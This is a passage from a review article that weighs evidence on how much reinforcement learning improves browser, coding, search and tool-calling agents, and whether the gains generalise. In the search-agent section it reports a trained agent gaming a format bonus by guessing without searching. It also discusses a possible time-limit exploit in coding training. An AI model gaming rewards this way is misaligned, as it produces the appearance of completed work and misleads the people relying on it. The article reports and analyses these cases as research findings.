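On Online-Mind2Web, reinforcement learning raised success from 83.7% to 88.2%. With 300 tasks, the margin of error on this 4.5-point gain is about 5.5 points, so the result alone isn't conclusive. The gain probably understates reinforcement learning's overall contribution, because the supervised model in the last cycle had already learned from successes by earlier reinforcement-trained versions. The 88.2% score is far above OpenWebRL's 67.0%, but the agents differ in size, training data and tools.

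The effect of tools is easiest to see on BrowseComp, a test of hard research questions. UI-TARS-2 answered 29.6% of the English questions correctly when it could use a terminal and other tools, and 7.0% when it could only use the graphical interface.

Gains from outcome rewards may not always carry over to new kinds of task. *ComputerSD* (2026) reports training an 8-billion-parameter model on some categories of OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of desktop tasks. With GRPO and only an outcome reward, success in those categories rose from 40.5% to 48.2%. In the categories left out of training, it fell from 23.0% to 21.6%, a change small enough to be chance. On a separate benchmark of Windows tasks, it rose from 19.2% to 23.3%. The paper's own method, which also uses feedback during the attempt to provide a training signal for each token, reached 47.5% in the trained categories and 27.5% in the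 untrained ones.

Companies disclose much less about their commercial agents. Yang and colleagues describe the training data and methods of such systems as closed. ByteDance has not released UI-TARS-2's weights, data or code, and OpenAI's developers have described ChatGPT agent's training only in outline. The best commercial agent in Yang and colleagues' comparison, a preview of Google's Gemini computer-use model, averaged 69.3% over the three web benchmarks with 100 steps. OpenAI's equivalent averaged 51.3%. Both previews date from 2025, and newer models would very probably score higher. Without scores from before and after reinforcement learning, outsiders can't tell how much of a commercial agent's ability comes from that training and how much from a stronger underlying model.

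## How much does it improve agents that code, search and call tools?

Outside the browser, published gains from reinforcement learning range from about 2 to more than 30 percentage points. The smallest gains came from a model already trained to imitate millions of examples. Most of the models have 32 to 106 billion parameters, which makes them larger than the browser agents.

### Coding agents

The obvious reward for a coding agent is whether its repair passes the project's tests, but running tests is slow and most repositories lack a ready-made set-up for it. Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RL*, trained a model without running any code. They collected bug reports from GitHub together with the changes that fixed the bugs. Meta's Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, read a report and the full contents of several files, some of which needed no change, and wrote an edit. An edit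 in the wrong format scored −1. Any other edit scored between 0 and 1 for its similarity to the developers' fix:

similarity = 2 × matching characters ÷ total characters in both versions

This reward measures how closely the model's fix resembles the developer's, not whether it works. If the fix is 100 characters long and the model gets one of them wrong, it scores 0.99, even if that character breaks the program. A correct fix written differently may score much lower. But a stricter reward, 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise, worked worse. A bug can be fixed in so many ways that the model almost never matched the developer's fix exactly, so the average reward stayed near zero.

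The model wrote one reply per bug and never saw the result of an action, so this was closer to training a chat assistant than an agent. Training covered about 819,000 attempts. Wei and colleagues also trained a supervised model on general data and written solutions generated from the same pool of GitHub changes. They then gave each model the right files for every problem in SWE-bench Verified and let it write a single repair.

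| Model | Edits in the right format | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 12.2% | 5.4% |
| Untrained, majority vote over 20 tries | 44.6% | 16.6% |
| Supervised | 96.2% | 29.6% |
| Reinforcement learning | 95.6% | 34.8% |

Much of the rise from 5.4% to 34.8% comes from learning the format. The untrained model solved 44% of the problems for which it wrote a readable edit, though these may have been easier than average. The supervised model is a fairer comparison because it had also learned the format. Reinforcement learning beat it by 5.2 points, just within the margin of error of about 6 points for two independent runs on 500 problems. The paper's headline score of 41.0% comes from generating 500 repairs per problem and choosing one using tests the model wrote. With 20 repairs per problem, the score was 33.6%.

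Wei and colleagues also tested the models on tasks that the reinforcement learning had not included. The rows for code libraries and for predicting inputs and outputs each show the average score on two tests.

| Task | Untrained | Supervised | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing short functions | 76.2% | 73.2% | 79.9% |
| Using code libraries | 28.8% | 25.0% | 28.8% |
| Predicting a program's input or output | 61.2% | 71.8% | 73.6% |
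| Mathematics, strict answer format | 63.2% | 54.0% | 73.7% |
| Mathematics, relaxed answer format | 70.9% | 71.7% | 73.7% |
| General knowledge | 86.5% | 85.3% | 86.8% |

The paper concludes that reinforcement learning improved general reasoning while supervised training made the model worse on average. The first claim is better supported than the second. Averaged over the five kinds of task, the supervised model loses 1.3 points when the mathematics answers are scored strictly but gains 0.7 with relaxed scoring. The reinforcement learning model gains 5.4 points with strict scoring and 3.8 with relaxed scoring. Part of its gain may come from learning to reason at greater length before answering, which would help less with a newer model that already does so.

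Agents that run code can learn from real test results. Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) describes a joint project with the Agentica team to train Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, on 4,500 repair tasks without a warm start. The agent could run shell commands, search the code, edit files and submit its work. It earned a reward of 1 if the repair passed a selection of the project's tests within five minutes, and 0 otherwise. Success on SWE-bench Verified rose from 23% to 42.2% after 200 training steps of 512 attempts each, which took six days on 64 Nvidia H100 chips. The team excluded tasks from the benchmark's repositories, so this gain is at rung 3 (new repositories behind the same interface). The better-known figure of 59% comes from making 16 attempts at each problem and choosing one.

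Agents trained by imitation scored not far below DeepSWE. Other 32-billion-parameter agents trained on recorded attempts scored between 34.4% and 40.2%, although they differ from DeepSWE in more than the training method. The team also fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on attempts by Anthropic's Claude models, and it scored slightly below the best of those agents. Reinforcement learning therefore beat imitation of Claude by only a few points, but it didn't need a stronger model to copy.

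The team then applied reinforcement learning to the fine-tuned models, but the models had not improved after 100 iterations. For small browser agents, however, a warm start was often essential. Qwen3-32B already solved 23% of the benchmark's problems, which is probably why it didn't need demonstrations to get started. The choice of tasks still mattered, as training helped little on two other collections of tasks, where often no attempt in a group succeeded.

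As training went on, the agent took more steps but wrote less in each. It wrote around 2,000 tokens when working out where a bug was, but only 100 to 200 when scrolling through a file. It also started to test unusual inputs and to look for existing tests that its fix might break, though the team gives only examples of this, not counts.

One cause may be that the team excluded from training any attempt that ran out of time, steps or context, even if its code passed the tests. Without this rule, an agent that fixed the bug in ten steps and then edited random files until it hit the limit would have earned full credit for the whole attempt. In a trial with a 14-billion-parameter model, the rule prevented or delayed a collapse in reward.

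The best-documented recent example is Rufus-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model that Chang and colleagues trained in stages at Amazon. Three of the stages trained it as an agent, first on general tool use, then on coding, and then on search. Each stage started from the model the previous one produced, so the fair way to measure a stage's effect is to compare the scores just before and after it.

| Stage | Training tasks | Benchmark | Before | After | Finished model |
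|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General tools | about 2,000 | MCP-Atlas | 35.0% | 42.8% | 45.3% |
| | | tau2-bench, shop | 74.0% | 83.8% | 85.3%, with a different simulated customer |
| Coding | about 4,000 | SWE-bench Verified | 65.6% | 67.8% | 65.6% |
| | | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 38.8% | 40.2% | 42.7% |
| Search | about 2,200 | BrowseComp | 34.2% | 37.2% | 37.1% |
| | | Seal-0 | 48.6% | 54.0% | 51.4% |
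| | | HLE-Verified | 47.7% | 51.1% | 51.1% |

The coding tasks came from public GitHub repositories and collections of command-line exercises. The agent's only tool ran shell commands, and it earned a reward of 1 if all of a task's tests passed at the end. The gains are too small to tell from noise. On Terminal-Bench, which has 89 tasks, the 1.4-point gain is about one task. The SWE-bench gain had also disappeared after the remaining stages.

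Chang and colleagues note that they stopped this stage when they ran out of computing power, well before the model stopped improving. But Rufus-Air also had less left to learn than DeepSWE, because its supervised training had included 549,000 examples of coding agents at work, a fifth of the training text. The finished model scores 15 points higher on SWE-bench Verified than the developer's own release of the same base model, GLM-4.5-Air, and it had all of that lead before the coding stage began. The team has no SWE-bench scores from earlier stages, so we can't tell how much of the lead came from imitation and how much from the other reinforcement learning.

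### Search agents

*Search-R1* (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models on about 170,000 factual questions from two collections. The agent wrote queries, a program returned passages from a copy of Wikipedia, and the agent earned a reward only if its final answer matched the reference answer. *Search-R1* tested the 7-billion-parameter model on seven collections of questions. With retrieved passages but no additional training, the model averaged 30.4%. Fine-tuning on successful search attempts raised that to 34.8%. Reinforcement learning reached 38.5% from the instruction-tuned version and 43.1% from the plain pretrained version. Five of the seven collections were not used in training, but they also contain short factual questions and use the same copy of Wikipedia, so the test is similar to the training.

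Rufus-Air's search stage used the open web and much harder questions. The agent could search, read whole pages and run short Python programs, with up to 100 tool calls per question. Chang and colleagues began with 36,614 questions and removed the ones that the model answered from memory at least once in eight tries, which were about a quarter of the total. The model then tried each remaining question eight times with its tools. It always succeeded on 31.4% of them and never on 15.5%, so nearly half would have given GRPO nothing to learn from. The team kept the roughly 2,200 questions that the model had answered correctly one to three times.

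A 32-billion-parameter judge model compared each answer with the reference answer and could give partial credit. An answer earned a positive reward only if the agent had made at least two successful tool calls. An earlier version of the reward included a small bonus for any answer in the required format, and the agent learned to collect it by guessing without searching.

GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation also mattered more with the noisy judge. Suppose that 15 of 16 attempts score 0 and the judge gives the other one 0.1 for a partly correct answer. With the division, that attempt gets an advantage of +3.75, the same as a fully correct answer would get. Without it, the partly correct answer would get 0.09 and a fully correct one 0.94. Chang and colleagues compared two runs that differed only in whether they used the division. The run without it scored higher at every check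 on held-out questions, with 55.8% to 64.8% against 49.7% to 58.7%. The division had made little difference in the WebShop and ALFWorld experiments, where programs computed the reward.

The stage raised scores by 3.0 points on BrowseComp, 5.4 on Seal-0 (a set of questions on which web searches return conflicting information) and 3.4 on HLE-Verified (a checked subset of Humanity's Last Exam). Each gain is within its margin of error if we treat the two runs as independent, but chance is less likely to explain all three together. The tests used a different search service from the one in training, so the agent hadn't merely learned the quirks of one search engine.

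At first, the agent used fewer tool calls, about 4 fewer in a typical successful attempt and about 7 fewer in a typical failed one. Later, long searches began to succeed more often. Attempts with more than 45 calls rose from 49 in an early sample to 133 in a late one, and their success rate rose from 24% to 43%.

In the final tests, the change in the length of attempts depended on the benchmark. On BrowseComp, whose questions need long chains of clues, the average attempt grew from 70.6 rounds of tool use to 75.3. On HLE-Verified, it shrank from 33.6 to 28.8, and results improved. More searching doesn't necessarily mean better work. The agent was right on 88% of the BrowseComp questions it finished within 25 rounds, but on fewer than 30% of those that took more than 50, mostly because it was stuck.

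On BrowseComp, the public release of GLM-4.5-Air runs 6.4 searches for every page it opens, so it relies mostly on the snippets in the search results. The finished search agent runs about 2.3 searches per page. But Rufus-Air already ran about 2.2 before its search stage, so the shift toward opening more pages per search must have come from earlier training rather than the search stage.

The harness raised the agent's BrowseComp score more than reinforcement learning did. During the tests, the agent kept a scratchpad of findings and open questions, and the harness removed older steps from its context. Without the scratchpad, the same model scored 10.7 points lower, more than three times the gain from reinforcement learning.

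### Tool-calling agents

Chen, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents*, report the largest gain of any study in this section. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model in AppWorld, where it operated simulated apps by writing code. Training used only 24 scenarios, each with three versions. The reward was the share of a task's checks the agent passed. Their algorithm resembles GRPO, but it compares each attempt with the average of the other attempts in its group.

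| Model | Normal test | Harder test |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 39.2% | 21.0% |
| Fine-tuned on its own successful attempts | 47.9% | 26.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 71.3% | 45.7% |
| OpenAI's o1, without this training | 61.9% | 36.7% |

The comparison with supervised training is unusually fair, because both methods started from the same model and learned from that model's own attempts in the same environment. Reinforcement learning gained 32 points on the normal test, almost four times as much as supervised training. The agent learned to read an app's documentation before calling its functions, to stop making up details such as passwords, and to try again after an error. Most of these habits would be useful with any set of tools, but the agent practised in the same simulated world in which it was tested.

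Rufus-Air's first agent stage came closer to testing a change of tools. Its tasks came from AgentWorldModel, a collection of 1,000 artificial environments, each with its own database and about 35 tools for reading and changing it. In a music-streaming environment, for example, the agent might have to create a playlist of an artist's most popular tracks. When it finished, a program, not a judge model, inspected the database and gave a reward of 1 if the playlist was right and 0 otherwise.

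The collection has 10,000 tasks. Chang and colleagues kept only the roughly 2,000 that the model solved sometimes but not reliably. They trained for 68 steps, with 64 attempts at each task and 3,072 attempts per step. That is about 209,000 attempts in total, so training took considerable compute despite the small number of tasks.

MCP-Atlas tests agents on 36 real tool servers with 220 tools, none of them built for the training environments. It also scores agents differently, by checking whether the final answer contains the right facts. The 7.8-point gain is well above the margin of error of about 4 points for 1,000 tasks, so it is good evidence that training in artificial environments can help with real tools, at least when the harness stays the same.

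The 9.8-point gain on tau2-bench's shop tasks is larger but less certain, because there are only 114 of them. The margin of error would be about 10 points with one attempt per task, and the team's four attempts per task narrow it somewhat. The tasks may also have been less new to the model than they look, because one of the datasets Rufus-Air had imitated, AReaL-tau2-data, appears from its name to have been made for customer service conversations like these. The gain still comes from reinforcement learning, which started after that stage.

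Scores also depend on which model plays the simulated customer. When Chang and colleagues changed that model, GLM-4.5-Air's score on the shop tasks rose from 57.0% to 80.7%. The before and after scores of 74.0% and 83.8% are comparable because they used the same customer. The finished model scored 85.3% with a different customer, so that score can't be used to measure further improvement.

Some of Rufus-Air's most striking results can't be credited to any one stage. On tau2-bench's telecoms tasks, the finished model scores 93.0%, compared with 32.7% for the public release of GLM-4.5-Air. The stage-by-stage results include no telecoms scores, so that 60-point lead could come from imitation, the tool stage or something later. The team also didn't test fine-tuning the model on its own successful attempts at the 2,000 tool tasks, so we know that the tool stage helped but not whether reinforcement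 learning was necessary.

### The strongest systems

Commercial models have improved much faster than any of these experiments suggest. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements of models' time horizons by the evaluation organisation METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. On largely software-based tasks, time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. They were around an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score.

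That last result could mean that practice on checkable tasks taught general skills, such as planning, noticing mistakes and keeping track of a long piece of work, but other explanations fit equally well. Developers may have trained the models directly on hard-to-score work, with judge models or human ratings as the reward. The underlying models may have been better before reinforcement learning began, or the harnesses may have improved. As with commercial browser agents, the developers haven't published the before-and-after scores that could separate these explanations, or a list of the tasks the models practised on.

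Results on hard-to-score tasks are also weaker in absolute terms. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the organisation's standard for its employees.

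Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a similar imbalance. It found an acceleration on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can check answers and labs have deliberately sought improvement. Epoch AI cautions that the acceleration may not extend to work that is harder to check. This pattern suggests that transfer from checkable tasks is at best partial. Some transfer is still possible, because a skill could carry over to other tasks and still improve faster on the ones the model practises.

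Even outsiders with special access can publish little evidence that would answer this question. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic showed the evaluators confidential information about how much AI was speeding up its research. It then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

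## Does it teach new abilities or make existing ones more dependable?

Training can raise an agent's success rate from 30% to 60% by enabling it to solve tasks that were out of its reach, or by making it succeed regularly on tasks it used to solve only occasionally. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued that reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming mostly makes existing abilities more dependable. Experiments with agents provide some evidence that it teaches new ones, but the most direct experiment used only a handful of problems.

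### The case from mathematics

Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning. They measured pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, for k as high as 1,024.

Suppose a model solves each of ten problems in 5% of attempts. Training raises that rate to 60% on eight of the problems and lowers it to zero on the other two. Accuracy on a single attempt rises from 5% to 48%. But with 100 attempts per problem, the untrained model has a 99% chance of solving each one (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰), while the trained model can solve at most eight. The untrained model overtakes the trained model at 32 attempts per problem.

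Yue and colleagues reported this kind of crossing in every model family they tested, including models of up to 32 billion parameters. The table shows one of their training runs, in which a 7-billion-parameter model was trained on competition mathematics. The scores are for 821 problems not used in that run.

| Training steps | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
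| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The 5.2-point fall in the last column is just outside the margin of error of about 4.6 points. On a separate set of 30 competition problems, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 23 at least once before training and 19 afterwards, and all 19 were among the original 23.

With so many attempts, a model may reach the right answer by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read each model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved in a school mathematics dataset. The untrained model had at least one valid solution for 24 out of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 out of 25. They also found that a model trained to imitate a stronger one beat its original version at every number of attempts, so pass@k can detect when training widens a model's range of abilities.

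*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) offers an explanation for the narrowing. Training reinforces solutions to problems the model already solves often, which can make it less likely to solve others. Once the model stops solving a problem altogether, training on its own attempts can no longer correct this.

### Would longer training help?

The main reply is that such training runs were too short. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) cites *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), which reported that prolonged reinforcement learning does extend the range of problems a model can solve.

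Training for longer can improve accuracy. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes a run that seemed to have levelled off, but another 2,000 steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, even with lenient marking of the answer's format. This gain doesn't settle whether training teaches new abilities, because making existing ones more dependable would also raise accuracy. The same paper reports on 29 problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong before training and right afterwards. Given 64 attempts at each, the untrained model solved all 29.

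Longer training alone can't be the answer either, since the range of solvable problems kept shrinking as training went on in Yue and colleagues' run. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports raising both pass@1 and pass@256 by finding problems at or beyond the edge of what the model can solve, adding guidance from a teacher model, and then applying reinforcement learning. This result agrees with Yue and colleagues' finding on imitation, because the new solutions came partly from the teacher.

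### Counting attempts and rounds

Yue and colleagues studied models that write one answer without any feedback, and suggested that agents might behave differently. An agent gets new information from its environment in every round. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, it has to look up the film, read the director's name and then search for that person. An agent limited to one search can't do this reliably, however many times it tries.

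Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, therefore vary two limits at once. Their measure, PASS@(k,T), is pass@k with each attempt limited to T rounds of interaction. If c of n attempts succeed within T rounds, the estimate for that problem is

PASS@(k,T) = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. When k equals n, the estimate is 1 if any attempt succeeded and 0 otherwise. With T = 0, the agent has no tools and the measure is the same as ordinary pass@k.

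The experiment compared three versions of Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model. One had no further training, one was trained on demonstrations for 200 questions, and one was trained on the same questions using GRPO, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. Each search returned one of ten paragraphs, two of which contained the evidence. The team then tested each version on 100 new questions of each kind, allowing 64 attempts per question and up to five searches per attempt. The mathematics problems allowed no searches and were unlike anything in the training.

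| Problems solved at least once, out of 100 | Untrained | Supervised | Reinforcement learning | Gained and lost by reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 84 | 89 | 84 | 3 gained, 3 lost |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 | 5 gained, 1 lost |
| Two dependent searches | 77 | 73 | 81 | 5 gained, 1 lost |

On the questions with dependent searches, reinforcement learning lowered success on a single attempt from 36.3% to 33.5%. The trained and untrained agents were about equal with four attempts, and the trained agent led by 4 points with 64. In mathematics, by contrast, the trained model starts ahead and the untrained one catches up with more attempts. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning gave the agent new abilities on tasks where one step builds on another.

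### Five problems gained, one lost

That conclusion depends on the six questions that only one of the two versions solved. If training had made no difference, either version would have been equally likely to be the one that solved each question. A split of five to one or more extreme, in either direction, would then occur 22% of the time (14 ÷ 64), so the result is compatible with chance.

Adding the questions with independent searches brings the totals to ten gained and two lost, which chance would produce about 4% of the time. But nobody planned that combination in advance, and the result also depends on when training stopped. After 850 of the 1,000 training steps, the agent solved 83 questions of one kind and 78 of the other, just one more of each kind than the untrained version.

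The comparison between the two training methods gives stronger evidence. On dependent searches, the reinforcement learning agent solved nine questions that the supervised agent never solved, while the supervised agent solved only one that the reinforcement learning agent never did. A split this uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time, although this was one of several comparisons in the study. It suggests that reinforcement learning preserved more of the range of questions the agent could solve than supervised training did, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning extended that range. The supervised agent's drop from 77 to 73 questions solved came from losing seven and gaining three, which could easily be due to chance.

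Zhai and colleagues attribute the nine-to-one split to the learning signal, because both methods used the same questions. However, the demonstrations all followed the same template of searching for one article's title and then the other's. Supervised training also took about 12 minutes, compared with 55 hours for reinforcement learning. The supervised agent tried an average of only 15 different query sequences in 64 attempts at a question, while the untrained agent tried 40 and the reinforcement learning agent 46. Extra attempts help less when an agent keeps repeating itself, and more varied demonstrations might have avoided the repetition.

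Failing 64 times also doesn't prove that an agent can't solve a question. An agent that succeeds in 1% of attempts will fail all 64 more than half the time (0.99⁶⁴ = 53%). At 95% confidence, 64 failures rule out only success rates above about 4.6%. The untrained agent might solve each of the five "new" questions once in a hundred tries. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually succeed, as would random typing. An experiment can only measure how many attempts a task takes.

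### Better reading or better searching?

According to Zhai and colleagues, training made the agent better at using the text it retrieved but hardly changed its search queries. They measured the untrained model's perplexity on 200 successful attempts by the trained agent. Higher perplexity means the text was harder for the model to predict. It averaged 2.07 for the queries and 3.08 for the reasoning and answers. But queries mostly repeat names from the question, so they are probably easier to predict whichever agent writes them.

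The five newly solved questions provide some support. The untrained agent usually found the first article, but then repeated the original question, searched too narrowly or picked out the wrong name. The trained agent copied the right name from the article and moved on. This is an improvement in reading, although its immediate effect is a better second query.

A further test separated searching from answering by having the untrained and trained models each answer from both their own search results and the other's. With the untrained agent's results, the untrained model answered 10 of 77 questions correctly and the trained model answered 11. With the trained agent's results, each answered 12 of 81. These differences of one or two questions are too small to support either explanation, though if anything they favour better searching.

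Zhai and colleagues also describe the change as a shift towards strategies the untrained agent already had, which is close to what Yue and colleagues say about mathematics. The disagreement is then mostly about whether a strategy too rare to appear in 64 attempts counts as an existing ability.

### Evidence from other agents

Yang and colleagues gave their browser agent up to four attempts at each task. It beat both the untrained model and the warm-started one at every number of attempts, and within four attempts it completed more than 90% of tasks on all three benchmarks. They suggest that the agent learned a richer set of strategies.

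Four attempts are too few to show this. On Online-Mind2Web, the untrained model succeeded in 32% of single attempts. No matter how those successes were spread across the tasks, four independent attempts could have raised its score to at most 79%, too low to catch up with the trained model. Judge errors also add up when only one attempt has to pass. If a judge wrongly accepts 10% of failures, an agent that never succeeds will still pass at least once in four attempts 34% of the time.

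Zhu and colleagues trained models of 4 and 8 billion parameters on tasks that included repeated attempts at a program, database queries, tool calls and a grid puzzle. The trained agents stayed ahead of the untrained ones with up to 128 attempts, whether they were trained with GRPO, GiGPO or PPO. Because these tests are broader than the six questions, they are better evidence that agents can depart from the pattern seen in mathematics, at least within 128 attempts.

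However, the trained agents did not choose better actions in general. When Zhu and colleagues put both versions of the 4-billion-parameter model in the same situations, the trained one chose the better action in only 46.8% of the programming situations and 42.8% of the puzzle situations. After the researchers introduced a mistake, these figures rose to 67.3% and 65.7%. The trained version was also more likely to finish the task after the mistake. It finished 38.5% of the time in programming and 51.3% in the puzzle, compared with 22.9% and 38.6% for the other version.

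Recovery takes extra turns. With eight attempts of up to ten turns each, training raised the 4-billion-parameter model's success rate on the programming task from 48.3% to 59.0%. With a quarter of the turns, the trained agent did worse than the untrained one (29.2% versus 34.0%), and it had no advantage on the other three tasks either.

On a long task, getting better at recovering from mistakes can look like a new ability. Suppose an agent makes a mistake on 20% of steps and never recovers. It will finish a 20-step task in 1.2% of attempts, and there is a 48% chance that it will fail 64 times in a row. If it learns to recover from half its mistakes, and has enough turns to do so, its success rate rises to 12% and it will almost certainly succeed at least once in 64 attempts. An experimenter could easily count the task as newly solvable, although the agent has only become more dependable.

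Results from Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025) suggest that some of the narrowing in the range of problems a model can solve comes from how developers train it rather than from reinforcement learning itself. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning*, they trained models with 4 and 7 billion parameters to solve competition mathematics with the help of code. Two versions of GRPO with a looser upper clipping limit raised both average accuracy and pass@32 by more than 10 points. A more conservative version, with a tighter limit and a strong penalty for drifting from the original model, raised accuracy but narrowed the range of problems solved. Each test had only 30 problems, so a 10-point gain is three problems.

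### What each answer would mean for transfer

If reinforcement learning only makes existing solutions more frequent, developers can estimate its limits in advance. They can run the agent many times on new tasks before training, and any task it never solves will probably stay unsolved afterward. Solving those tasks would then require a stronger underlying model or demonstrations from a better agent. If reinforcement learning can build new abilities, practice on harder tasks could also help. The agent experiments can't settle this for the largest systems, because they used models of only 4 to 8 billion parameters.

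Greater dependability may still transfer well. Recovering from a failed tool call is useful with almost any set of tools, whereas a new ability may be specific to the environment where the agent learned it. Most users also need dependability, because one success in 64 attempts is useful only if a program can identify it and the failed attempts do no harm.

Narrowing is the greater danger for transfer, because in an unfamiliar environment an agent may need a strategy that it dropped because it rarely worked in training. In Zhai and colleagues' experiment, practice with search neither widened nor narrowed the range of mathematics problems the model could solve, but a single unrelated test can't show which strategies it had lost elsewhere.

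## Do the gains carry over to harder tasks and to environments never seen in training?

Most controlled studies use models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. In these models, the gains carry over well to harder tasks in the same environment but poorly to other environments. One study found that training raised scores by 41 to 51 points in the environments the agent trained in and by about 3 points in others. Another found that scores in other environments mostly fell.

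### What earlier work suggested

The title of *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) serves as a slogan for the view that the gains carry over to new tasks. Chu and colleagues trained an 11-billion-parameter model with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and with reinforcement learning (RL), then changed the task. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards to make 24, with face cards worth 10 in training and 11, 12 or 13 in the test. RL raised success in the test from 11.5% to 15.0%, while SFT lowered it to 3.4%. In a navigation task, the model learned to give directions by compass point and then had to use "left" and "right". RL raised the share of correct moves with the new directions from 80.8% to 91.8%, while SFT cut it to 1.3%. Most of these tests changed the rules or actions of a familiar task. The closest to a new environment was a move from routes in New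 York to routes in other cities, where RL raised the score from 16.7% to 77.8%.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, found a similar contrast after training on mathematics alone. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model either by rewarding correct answers or by having it imitate a larger model's correct solutions. Across four tests of other reasoning, including science and programming, the average rose from 30.2% to 51.0% with reinforcement learning and to 45.3% with imitation. (The paper gives 60.0% for reinforcement learning, but its four scores average 51.0%.) Across four tests that need less reasoning, such as following instructions, the average rose from 45.7% to 53.2% with reinforcement learning and fell to 21.1% with imitation. But imitation scored slightly higher on the one test of planning for agents, with 68.6% against 65.4%.

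Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) reached a much less hopeful conclusion in *Breaking Barriers*. They compared 18 published models before and after reinforcement learning and found an average gain of 2.9 points in the domains covered by training and an average loss of 3.2 points in other domains. Eight of the models got worse even in the domains they were trained on, so poor training may explain part of the loss. The team therefore trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on one domain at a time. Training on mathematics improved programming, but training on either one lowered scores on knowledge-heavy subjects such as law and medicine. The effect also depended on the starting model, as the same mathematics training lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average in other domains by 1.8 points but raised that of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model by 1.4.

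Different starting models may also explain much of the disagreement between these papers. Huan and colleagues began with a model that had no training in following instructions and scored only 10% on a test of conversational questions. Such a model can improve on many tests just by learning to answer properly. Hu and colleagues deliberately chose models whose starting versions could already answer properly.

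Later work has questioned the comparison with supervised training. Lin (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, traced much of the supervised models' failure to training prompts that never varied. With varied prompts and written reasoning in the demonstrations, supervised models matched or beat reinforcement learning in Lin's tests, which included larger versions of a box-pushing puzzle. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that Chu and colleagues' demonstrations contained no long written reasoning and that Huan and colleagues trained for a relatively short time. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, found that supervised training generalised as well as reinforcement learning when both could draw on the same total number of attempts. Weak demonstrations therefore explain much of reinforcement learning's apparent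 advantage. Comparing the two methods also doesn't show how far an agent's gains will carry over to new tasks.

### Seven practice environments

Two studies from early 2026 measured transfer by training an agent in one text-based environment and testing it in others: *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* by Xi, Guo and colleagues, and *Paying Less Generalization Tax* by Liu, Guan and colleagues.

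| Environment | What the agent does | Study |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Searches a simulated store and buys a product that meets a request | Both |
| ALFWorld | Does household chores, such as finding two knives and putting them in a drawer | Both |
| SearchQA | Answers factual questions with the help of a search engine | Xi |
| TextCraft | Gathers ingredients and crafts items from the game Minecraft | Xi |
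| BabyAI | Follows short instructions in a grid of rooms, such as "go to the yellow ball" | Xi |
| Sokoban | Pushes a box onto a target without getting it stuck against a wall | Liu |
| SciWorld | Runs laboratory experiments, such as testing whether a substance conducts electricity | Liu |

### Harder tasks in the same environment

Xi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of 3 and 7 billion parameters with GRPO. They divided each environment's tasks into easy and hard by how often the untrained 7-billion-parameter model succeeded in eight attempts. They then trained one agent on the easy tasks and another on the hard ones. The table shows the 7-billion-parameter model's scores on hard test tasks, averaged over eight attempts per task.

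| Environment | Untrained | Trained on easy tasks | Trained on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 17.4 | 77.5 | 81.4 |
| ALFWorld | 21.4 | 89.7 | 94.6 |
| BabyAI | 47.9 | 76.1 | 77.9 |
| TextCraft | 16.0 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| SearchQA | 10.4 | 21.1 | 27.0 |

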